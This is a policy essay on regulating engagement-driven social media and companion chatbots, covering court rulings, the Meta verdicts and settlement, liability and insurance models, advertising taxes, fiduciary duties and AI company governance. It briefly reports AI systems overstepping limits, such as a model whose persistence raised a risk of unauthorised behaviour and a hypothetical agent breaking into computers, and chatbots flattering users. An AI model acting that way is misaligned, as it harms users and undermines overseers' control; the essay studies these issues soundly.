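States won several important rulings in 2026. California's SB 976 bars platforms from sending minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. On 5 August, Judge Edward Davila refused to block key parts of the law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Meta, TikTok and YouTube relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that protects a platform's choices about which content to allow. Davila replied that a feed based on predicted behaviour is "a mirror that reflects back to users their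 own perceived interests". For example, a platform promotes cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, not because its managers approve of them.

In October, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a law that bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The judges ruled 3–0 that the law was probably neutral about content and would probably survive a full challenge (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*). The court also rejected a challenge to Georgia's law restricting social media use by under-16s (Reason, 2026, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media*). The Sixth Circuit appeals court had ruled for Ohio in June. In *netchoice*, a collection of their Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis criticise the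 Ohio ruling for relying on alarming stories and ignoring evidence that social media's effects on children are more complicated.

Challengers had some success in 2025, when the Ninth Circuit blocked a part of SB 976 that required platforms to hide the number of likes from minors by default. The Florida and California cases aren't over, because these rulings concern whether the states may enforce the laws while the litigation continues. The trade group NetChoice is also challenging an Arkansas law on addictive design and, since November, a New York law that requires warning messages. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) presents the warnings as forcing websites to speak for the state. If the courts agree, companies might use the same argument against break reminders. The argument may be weaker against a notice that a chatbot isn't human, because that is a plainer statement of fact.

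The Eleventh Circuit noted that Florida's law applies only to platforms that children use heavily. A platform meets the threshold if at least 10% of its users under 16 spend two hours a day or more on it, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. A narrow scope may help a law survive in court, but companies can manipulate this metric. If 110 of a platform's 1,000 users under 16 spend that long on it, the platform could get below the threshold by helping 11 of them cut down. It could also sign up 150 light users under 16, which would lower the share to 9.6% without reducing how much time the 110 spend on it.

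These rulings may protect laws on chatbots less than laws on feeds. A ban on excessive praise restricts what a chatbot tells a child, so a court might treat it as a rule about content. Limits on time or on training signals apply whatever the chatbot says, and are closer to the feed rules that Davila upheld. A company could still argue that choosing how to train a chatbot is an editorial decision. Legislators may have to choose a rule that is harder to check from outside if they want it to survive a legal challenge.

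### Vague wording and lost personalisation

Companies also object that they can't tell what some of these laws forbid. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) called for objective requirements that a regulator could test on product features. The Arkansas law is even vaguer. It prohibits designs that could "cause" a user to become addicted to social media, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). A company can't know in advance which designs a court will blame for a particular person's addiction.

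Unclear or very broad rules can lead companies to withdraw a product. California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. Newsom vetoed it over concerns that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). Almost any language model is capable of a harmful reply if someone tries hard enough. Adam's Law avoids this problem by requiring reasonable measures against the behaviour.

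A regulator could make a term like "excessive praise" more precise by publishing a test. It might give a chatbot 500 weak business plans, ask a panel of people to respond to the same plans, and investigate if the chatbot praised far more of them than the panel did. Companies would know what to aim for, but some would train their models to pass that test, so the regulator would need to keep some of the plans secret and replace them regularly.

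Rules against prolonging use can also remove features that help people. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey (2026) argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that SB 976 deprives teenagers of recommendations that help them find what other people have to say. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the chatbot's expressive voice may have done users some good, but a ban on every feature that increases use would have removed it.

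Memory is the most difficult case because a tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes can teach better, but remembering a child's worries can also make a companion chatbot harder to leave. Adam's Law exempts information needed for a user's preferences, including educational settings, and lets children of 16 and over return to saved conversations if the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. Companies could measure the drawbacks of the stricter default before it takes effect in July 2027 by turning memory off for a random group of teenagers. They could then compare that group's schoolwork, loneliness and time spent with the chatbot with those of teenagers who kept memory on.

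## Making companies pay for harm through liability, insurance and taxes

A company that has to pay for the harm its product does will treat that harm as a cost and look for ways to reduce it, so the regulator doesn't need to know which metric a team is pursuing. A lawsuit determines what the company pays after the harm, insurance turns the risk of that payment into a yearly premium, and a tax can charge for a risky activity whether or not anyone sues. But these charges change the product only if managers pass them on to the team that trains or releases the model.

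### How large the payment has to be

Suppose a companion-app company can choose how strongly its chatbot nudges people to return, a setting we call w. The company earns 20w − w² million dollars a year, because each increase in w adds less than the one before, and the chatbot does 12w million dollars of harm to users. Without liability, the company chooses w = 10, which maximises its earnings at $100 million but does $120 million of harm to users.

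The best setting for the company and its users together is the one at which a little more w would earn as much as it harms. That means 20 − 2w = 12, so w = 4. The company will stop there by itself only if each extra dollar of harm adds a dollar to what it expects to pay. If H is the harm, q the chance that a court holds the company liable, and D the damages it would then owe, the expected payment is q × D. Setting that equal to H gives:

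D = H/q

Polinsky and Shavell show in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that if only one harmful act in four leads to a payment, damages have to be four times the harm.

| Rule | Setting chosen | Company's profit after expected damages | Harm to users | Joint gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 10 | $100m | $120m | −$20m |
| Damages equal the harm, one-in-four chance of paying | 8.5 | $72m | $102m | −$4m |
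| Damages are four times the harm, same chance | 4 | $16m | $48m | +$16m |
| Same, but the company has only $200m to pay with | 10 | $50m | $120m | −$20m |

In the last row, the company would owe $480 million if it lost, but it can't pay more than $200 million, so harm beyond that amount costs it nothing. The careful setting would become more profitable only if the company had at least about $336 million to lose.

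Damages can also be too high. If the chance of paying were really one in two, quadruple damages would cost the company 24w on average. That is more than it could earn at any setting, so it would drop even the mild version of the feature, which was worth having.

The rule also fails when the harm is spread across many people. If 20 million users share the $120 million loss, each loses $6, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The chance that the company has to pay falls close to zero, and no realistic multiple makes up for it. Someone has to combine the small claims, usually through a class action or a suit by a state. Delay also reduces the cost to the company. At 8% interest, $100 million due in ten years costs it only about $46 million today.

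### The cases against Meta

The largest test of this approach so far is in social media. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. Meta is appealing. A single $6 million award is trivial for either company, but thousands of families have sued Meta, and 2,000 similar verdicts would total $12 billion.

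A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about risks to young people. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been informed. The jurors counted 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. Their count is equivalent to about 38% of Instagram's monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024.

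A fixed penalty per person addresses harm spread thinly across many people, because the state can bring claims that no family would bring alone. But the penalty is the same however much harm each person suffered, so a teenager who lost some sleep counts as much as one whom a predator found through the app.

In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second half of the case without a jury. He ruled in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that Instagram and Facebook had contributed to a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms a whole community, such as a factory polluting the air with smoke. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the damage over five years. PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that $420 million is for treatment.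 Meta said it would appeal.

#### How much of the harm was Meta's?

Courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the plaintiff's injury. That question is hard to answer for depression, which has many causes. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for New Mexico, estimated that 21% of the state's children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media.

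Suppose 1,000 children each suffer $100,000 of harm and social media caused 21% of the cases. If statistics are the only evidence, no child can show that social media probably caused their harm, so the companies pay nothing for the $21 million of harm they caused. If social media had caused 60% of the cases, every child could win, and the companies would pay for all the harm, including the 40% they didn't cause. Charging the companies only for the share of the harm they caused avoids both errors. This is easier when a state sues, because nobody has to work out which children social media harmed.

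Biedscheid did something close to this when he reduced the fund to reflect Meta's market share, noting that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and others had also contributed to the harm. Market share is a rough guide to responsibility, since a company with half the users could do much more or less than half the harm.

The 21% estimate is the weaker part. Ward based it on earlier research and a 2023 survey of students, adjusting for the other influences the survey recorded. If unhappy teenagers turn to social media and the survey missed some of the reasons for their unhappiness, the estimate is too high. Meta's lawyers cited a National Academies report that lists poverty, isolation and gun violence among the proposed explanations for teenagers' declining mental health. Like excessive damages, an overestimate can drive out features that do more good than harm. Randomised tests of individual features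 would be better evidence, and Meta is well placed to run them.

#### The settlement with the states

Meta went on trial again in Oakland, California, on 18 August, this time against four states. Eight days later it settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, by PPC Land's count of the signatories. Meta (2026) counts 52 attorneys general because it includes Texas, which PPC Land found listed only as a state that could still join. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

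PPC Land added up the payments listed in the agreement and found that Meta must pay $12.19 billion and might have to pay as much as $17.21 billion. Most of it is due in ten yearly instalments. The remaining $5.02 billion depends on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube become bound by similar limits on teenagers' use, and whether the most profitable of them make comparable payments. Meta puts the maximum at about $18 billion.

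### What Meta had to change

| Feature for users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | at most 90 hours a month | two hours a day, unless a parent agrees to more |
| Night | no push notifications from 10pm to 7am | the same, and no access to feeds from midnight to 6am |
| Like counts | hidden unless a parent agrees | hidden unless a parent agrees |
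| Autoplay | no change | teenagers can turn it off, and parents can insist on it |
| Infinite scroll | no change | no change |
| Ranking of posts | no change | teenagers can choose a chronological feed |
| Oversight | Meta reports to the court twice a year | an independent auditor for five years |

Both sets of limits exempt some uses, such as messages from friends. The New Mexico limit works out at three hours a day, so it will affect only heavy users. In that state, the top 1% of teenage users spend at least 4 hours 50 minutes a day on Facebook.

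Neither the order nor the settlement changes what Meta's ranking system maximises, even though Biedscheid found in the New Mexico case that Meta had designed its features to optimise engagement and that they harmed teenagers. He also quoted an expert witness, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, on what Meta could optimise instead. Narayanan suggested asking users more often what they value, giving more weight to well-being, and measuring value over the long run rather than in very short experiments.

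Biedscheid nevertheless granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". He found the state's requests too vague to enforce and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He compared the requests to putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Meta had introduced that analogy to limit what the court could order. He did not restrict infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because restricting only Meta could damage it while its rivals kept using those features.

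The settlement goes a little further because teenagers can choose a chronological feed, which removes engagement ranking from their home page. Meta must offer the choice every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and it can't design the prompt to favour either answer. Teenagers who ignore the prompt keep the personalised feed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, who says the agreement relies too much on parents instead of confronting "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms".

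The two-hour daily limit leaves Meta little to gain from tempting teenagers who have already reached it, but Meta still gains from increasing another teenager's daily use from 40 minutes to 120. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit, and PPC Land points out that this gives Meta a reason to move teenagers towards longer videos. However, the agreement forbids Meta from suggesting these videos to someone who has just reached the limit.

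### Whether the sums are large enough

Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or about $650 million a day. The figures below show how long Meta would take to earn the amount of each payment at that rate.

| Payment | Amount | Time to earn it from advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, shared with YouTube | $6 million | 13 minutes |
| New Mexico jury's penalty | $375 million | 14 hours |
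| New Mexico repair fund | $567 million | 21 hours |
| Settlement, guaranteed part | $12.19 billion | 19 days |
| Settlement, maximum | $17.21 billion | 26 days |

Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) compares the two New Mexico sums, which total $942 million, with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. It also reports that Meta's shares fell by less than half a percent after the ruling. The settlement's guaranteed yearly instalment of $1.17 billion is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which India Currents gives as $201 billion.

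Under the formula, damages should depend on the harm and the chance of paying, not the size of the company, so the comparisons that make these payments look tiny use the wrong measure. The payments can also be compared with what Meta earned from the young people concerned. In *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual ad revenue from U.S. youth*, Raffoul and colleagues (2023) estimated that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from Americans under 18 in 2022. Each guaranteed instalment is roughly a quarter of that, a substantial charge on this part of the business.

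The bigger weakness is that the instalments are fixed, so Meta owes the same amount whether teenagers spend more or less time on Instagram next year. The contingent part depends on what Meta's rivals do. The threat of further lawsuits could still give Meta a financial reason to reduce future harm, because the settlement leaves claims by individuals and school districts in place.

A comparison with New Mexico also shows how much less a company can pay by settling. The two New Mexico awards come to about $440 per resident, while the $1.5 billion guaranteed in California's settlement comes to about $39. California accepted less money in exchange for certainty and changes to the product, whereas New Mexico could lose some or all of its awards on appeal. Meta also had a reason to avoid a verdict. Associated Press reports that the company told the court that penalties in the Oakland case could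 reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that unlikely, if not impossible.

### Claims against AI companies

The Meta settlement does little about chatbots. A new social media service that attracts enough American teenagers can join the list of rivals whose limits affect Meta's, but the agreement excludes services that are mainly AI chatbots. A teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can move to a companion app. However, Biedscheid's order bars Meta's own chatbots from romantic or sexualised conversations with New Mexico users under 18.

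Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

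Suing a company for misdescribing its product may do little to change what the company trains the product to do. In New Mexico, where the jury's verdict was about misleading statements, Biedscheid made better disclosure central to his order. OpenAI could respond to a similar judgment by writing clearer warnings, without changing its reward signals. A claim that the design itself is defective bears more directly on what the product is trained to optimise, because the plaintiff has to explain what the company should have built instead.

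Causation may be easier to examine for a chatbot than for a feed, because there is a written record of what the chatbot told the user, but it is still hard to prove. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had already been at risk. A jury would have to decide what Raine would have done without the chatbot, which it couldn't determine from the transcript.

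#### The free-speech objection

Making companies pay damages for harmful speech can also discourage useful speech. A chatbot company that fears lawsuits might refuse to discuss depression, which would fail the many people who ask about it for good reasons. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* reports the criticism that states are using lawsuits to get rules they could never pass, because some of Meta's new obligations would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them.

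Meta agreed to those terms, but this only partly answers the objection, since it agreed during a trial that by its own account could have cost it $1.4 trillion. A better reply is that many claims concern design rather than any particular message. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not block that state's design claims against Meta. In a 2025 case over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The companies later agreed to settle, so no appeal court resolved the question.

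The argument based on product design is weaker for flattery, as it is for a ban on excessive praise. Courts may therefore protect flattery, even though it is the behaviour for which making companies pay for harm would be most useful.

#### Europe's new rules on software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work.

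American juries can raise D by awarding punitive damages. The European directive provides only for compensation, so it has to work by raising q:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely.
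- A developer can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arrived in a later update, if it controlled the update.

These provisions suit a case like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, where a training change altered a product people already used. A disclosure order could cover the developer's test results and reward signals.

The directive doesn't cover purely economic losses, such as money a user loses by following bad financial advice. Nor does it cover the loss of a friendship that ended because a chatbot kept telling someone he was right. Its preamble also states that information is not a product. Developers are likely to argue that a chatbot's advice is information, and courts will have to decide. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

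#### The draft SAFE AI Act

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The clause targets externalities, such as the harm done when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers while doing a job for its user. The victim has no contract with the developer and no chance to choose a safer product. A user whom a chatbot has flattered is not a third party in the ordinary sense, so the clause would probably not help her. The word "unintended" could also let some developers escape liability. A developer that trained a model to maximise return visits, and got them, might argue that the model's behaviour was intended.

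### What insurers will cover

Insurance can solve the problem of a company that can't afford to pay damages. Suppose the companion-app company has to buy cover for the full quadruple damages. An insurer that can see the setting w would charge 12w million dollars a year, before its own costs and profit, so the company would choose w = 4 and pay $48 million. The company would then have to budget for the harm every year, years before any verdict.

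If the insurer can't see w, it has to charge a flat premium. If that premium were $48 million, the company would raise w to 10, because doing so would no longer cost it anything, and the insurer would expect to pay out $120 million. A premium of $120 million would exceed the company's whole profit, so the insurer would have little choice but to stop offering cover.

Insurers have begun moving to exclude AI claims from the policies they sell to businesses. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply them. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to businesses' general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. A company with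 such an exclusion in its policy is still liable, but has to pay any damages itself.

Insurers worry most that many claims could arrive at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 of them and set aside $100 million. But if all 10,000 businesses use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the claims from that one year could bankrupt the insurer.

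Some specialists do sell cover. Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pays out when a model performs worse than it did at its initial assessment. This gives customers a reason to watch for deterioration, but the policy would not cover sycophancy that was already present at that assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard. Insurers use audits to observe w, and the value of an audit depends on whether the auditors examine what the company rewards.

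The largest developers need more cover than this market offers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one person it spoke to put the figure much lower. Even the higher figure is less than the New Mexico jury's penalty against Meta. Existing policies may not help either. A Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it in the social media cases, because the policies covered accidents and the plaintiffs had described deliberate design decisions. Optimising for engagement is also deliberate, so insurers may never price its risks into the usual liability policy.

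#### Small companies

A large company can pay damages out of revenue, while a start-up without insurance may have to close after one lawsuit, even if it wins. Strict liability could therefore leave the market to companies such as Meta and Google. But a small company can also do great harm, and if it were exempt, its users would bear the losses.

Under the European directive, injured people can still claim against small developers, but a larger manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover damages from that firm. The larger company then has a reason to check the software before using it. Governments could also require insurance and help fund a shared pool for small developers, but the pool would have to charge riskier companies more to preserve the incentive to take care.

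### A tax on digital advertising

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), economists at MIT, proposed in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* that the United States tax a company's annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million at 50%. They argue that advertising leads platforms to hold people's attention by provoking strong emotions, and that a high tax would encourage other business models, such as subscriptions. The tax would not require proof that a particular company had harmed a particular person.

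For a company that keeps its advertising, the effect of the tax depends on how much an extra hour of use costs to provide. A social media company spends very little on another hour of scrolling, so it would still profit from that hour after a 50% tax on advertising revenue, and it would design much the same feed as before. A chatbot costs more to run. If an extra conversation brings in 3 cents of advertising and uses 2 cents of computing, the company makes a cent. After the tax, it loses half a cent, so it no longer has a reason to prolong the conversation.

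The tax could have more effect on the choice of business model. Suppose a company can earn $30 a year from each user through advertising or $20 through subscriptions. If the tax cuts the advertising figure to $15, the company switches to subscriptions. Many people who used the service for free would then have to pay or leave.

If ChatGPT's advertising stayed at its December 2026 rate of $3 billion a year and all of it were taxable, OpenAI would owe $1.25 billion. But the tax would not have prevented the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released about nine months before it began showing ads. A tax on revenue also applies equally to time that users were glad to spend and time they regretted.

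The taxes governments have enacted are much lower. Since 2020, the United Kingdom has charged 2% on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax raised £358 million in its first year, according to the National Audit Office. Austria charges 5% on online advertising, and Maryland charges up to 10%.

These taxes have raised money, but there is no good evidence that they changed how any platform ranks posts. Google added a 2% fee to ads shown in the UK and 5% to those shown in Austria. On a £100 advert, a British customer pays £102 and Google owes about £2 in tax, so it keeps almost as much as before. At the 50% rate that Acemoglu and Johnson want, Google would have to double its prices to keep the same amount, and many advertisers would go elsewhere. The enacted taxes therefore can't show how a company would respond to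 a rate that high.

Maryland tried to stop companies from listing its tax as a separate charge on customers' bills, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that this violated their freedom of speech. The ruling left the tax in place. A local florist who spends about £500 on search ads is far below any threshold for paying these taxes but still pays the platform's fee.

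## Changing duties, ownership and pay inside the company

Damages and taxes change a product only if managers respond to them. Other tools act on managers directly by changing whose interests they must serve, who can dismiss them and what earns them a bonus.

### A duty of loyalty to users

A trustee who invests a client's money in her own business breaks the law even if the investment does well. Because the client relies on her in a relationship of trust, she owes a duty of loyalty, which legally requires her to put the client's interests before her own. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that companies owe a similar duty to people who use their AI assistants over a long period.

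The argument starts from three features of the relationship: the company controls how the assistant behaves, users can't check whether it is serving them, and they come to rely on it as they share personal details and build habits around it. These features aren't enough to create the duty, because employers also control things that matter greatly to their staff. In Lange's view, the duty arises because the company designs the assistant to appear attentive and concerned for the user, which invites reliance. Courts can treat such an invitation as binding even when the contract denies it.

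A companion chatbot makes a stronger invitation than a single-task tool, but Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant also qualifies if someone uses it for months and entrusts it with personal information. The duty falls on whoever makes the relevant decision, so a developer could owe it for training and a deployer for monitoring.

Whether a metric breaches the duty depends on its connection to the company's own interests:

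- A signal that tracks benefit to users creates no conflict.
- A satisfaction rating is an imperfect proxy, so relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the rating misleads but doesn't correct it because that would cost engagement.
- A metric tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict of interest whenever engagement and user welfare come apart.

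By this test, the thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's April 2025 update was a satisfaction rating, while the daily return rate that reportedly favoured the flattering version was a conflict of interest. As with the trustee, nobody would have to prove that a user suffered harm, but someone would still have to run trials to find out whether engagement had diverged from users' welfare.

A company with such a conflict must eliminate it if possible. If not, it must neutralise it, meaning that it must stop the conflict from influencing its decisions. Lange proposes four ways to do this:

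1. Separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that decide on training, evaluation and when the system should intervene.
2. Have independent reviewers check training and evaluation against users' interests.
3. Keep records of the reasons for each decision that affects users.
4. Make identifiable people accountable for those decisions.

If these measures fail, the company must stop the conflicted activity. Lange expects neutralising these conflicts to be harder for AI than for financial advice. An adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but an engagement metric may be part of what the model learns from.

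Separating reviewers from the product team protects users only if the reviewers can hold back a release. At OpenAI, the team that looked after ChatGPT's tone was separate from the product team and had doubts about the April update, but managers released it anyway.

Lange also derives a duty of good faith, which could make flattery harder to remove. In one example, a company makes its assistant challenge users more often because it thinks this is good for them. It announces the change in advance and accepts a loss of engagement. Lange argues that this can still breach the duty, because users did not authorise the company to impose its view of what is good for them. The company would need a stronger justification and should consider letting users keep the old behaviour. Changes required by law are exempt. On this view, the people who protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o had a legitimate complaint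 even if the newer model was better for them.

### The conflict with shareholders

The idea of applying such duties to technology companies predates chatbots. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2016) proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users duties like those that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. Balkin and Zittrain give three reasons: these services have become nearly indispensable, they collect information that could be used against users, and they can monitor users far better than users can monitor them. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) adds that a properly designed duty would be compatible with constitutional protection of speech.

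Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, reply that the duty would solve few of the problems with online platforms, and those only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, argues that the two duties conflict because these companies sell users' attention. Khan and Pozen also fear that the label would make governments complacent. The LPE Project's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, a summary of their argument, traces many of the harms to Facebook's business model and market dominance, which a promise of loyalty would leave in place.

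The legal part of this objection is easier to answer. Directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, as safety law does. Investment firms already owe duties to clients while their directors owe duties to shareholders. Tuch defends Balkin's model against Khan and Pozen in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*.

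Commercial incentives are the harder problem, because a company that makes its money from attention would have a reason to interpret the duty as narrowly as possible. Lange tries to avoid this by limiting the duty to long-term use of AI assistants and requiring changes to how the company is organised. Lange offers these measures as a complement to regulation and competition policy, and doesn't propose a legal remedy for individual users.

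### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI and Anthropic have already loosened their directors' duty to shareholders by becoming public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

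This form gives directors more freedom but requires little of them. Suppose making a chatbot more flattering would raise profits by $50 million a year. The directors could reject the change without showing that rejection was best for shareholders. They could also approve it after weighing users' interests, and a Delaware court would normally accept an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it.

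Users can't sue to enforce the balance, because Delaware law gives that right only to stockholders. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it can choose its own measures and needn't hire an outside assessor. Anthropic goes further by promising an annual public report. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company assesses itself against five broad aims, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety.

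Being a public benefit corporation matters most when someone wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests.

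### Who can overrule the managers

Because the corporate form compels so little, both companies have a separate body with power over the board.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it can appoint and remove | all | four of seven |
| Financial stake | 26% of the company | none |
| Stated power over a release | its safety committee can halt one | no explicit power found |
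| Main doubt | many of its directors also sit on the company's board | its full terms are secret |

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board. But by default, OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to change that decision.

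Terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make safety and security decisions. This resembles a duty of loyalty for one class of decisions. The requirement would matter a great deal for engagement metrics if OpenAI treated flattery as a safety question, but the company could classify it as a question of style.

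Anthropic's Trust works more slowly. Its members, who hold no shares in the company, elect directors. Those directors can replace the chief executive, who can change what teams work towards. Each step requires people to risk a public conflict over what may look like a small product decision. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to refer the release of a dangerous model to the board.

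It is also unclear how much the Trust can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes a right to advance notice of certain important board actions. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

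Even the Trust's majority on the board has depended on keeping its seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

#### Have these bodies changed a commercial decision?

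The best-known attempt failed in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Fortune attributes the dismissal partly to reported safety concerns, but an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust. In either case, the board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't run the company without its staff.

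A safety concern delayed an OpenAI launch in September 2026, but not through the Foundation. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so outside pressure may also have contributed.

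Ben & Jerry's is a clearer example from outside AI. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several US states then withdrew pension money from Unilever. The board had changed a commercial decision, but Unilever got round it in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company so that sales could continue. Speaking to Fortune, the law professor Jesse Fried criticised the arrangement because Unilever couldn't easily remove the board, however much damage it did. A board that no one can remove may resist commercial pressure better but may also be harder to correct when it is wrong.

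### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. A listing makes growth figures more important, because investors compare them every quarter. OpenAI was already under pressure to justify a valuation of $852 billion before it listed its own shares, when it announced its advertising target for the year on 31 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026). Its second-quarter revenue had risen by 18%, compared with more than 50% at Anthropic.

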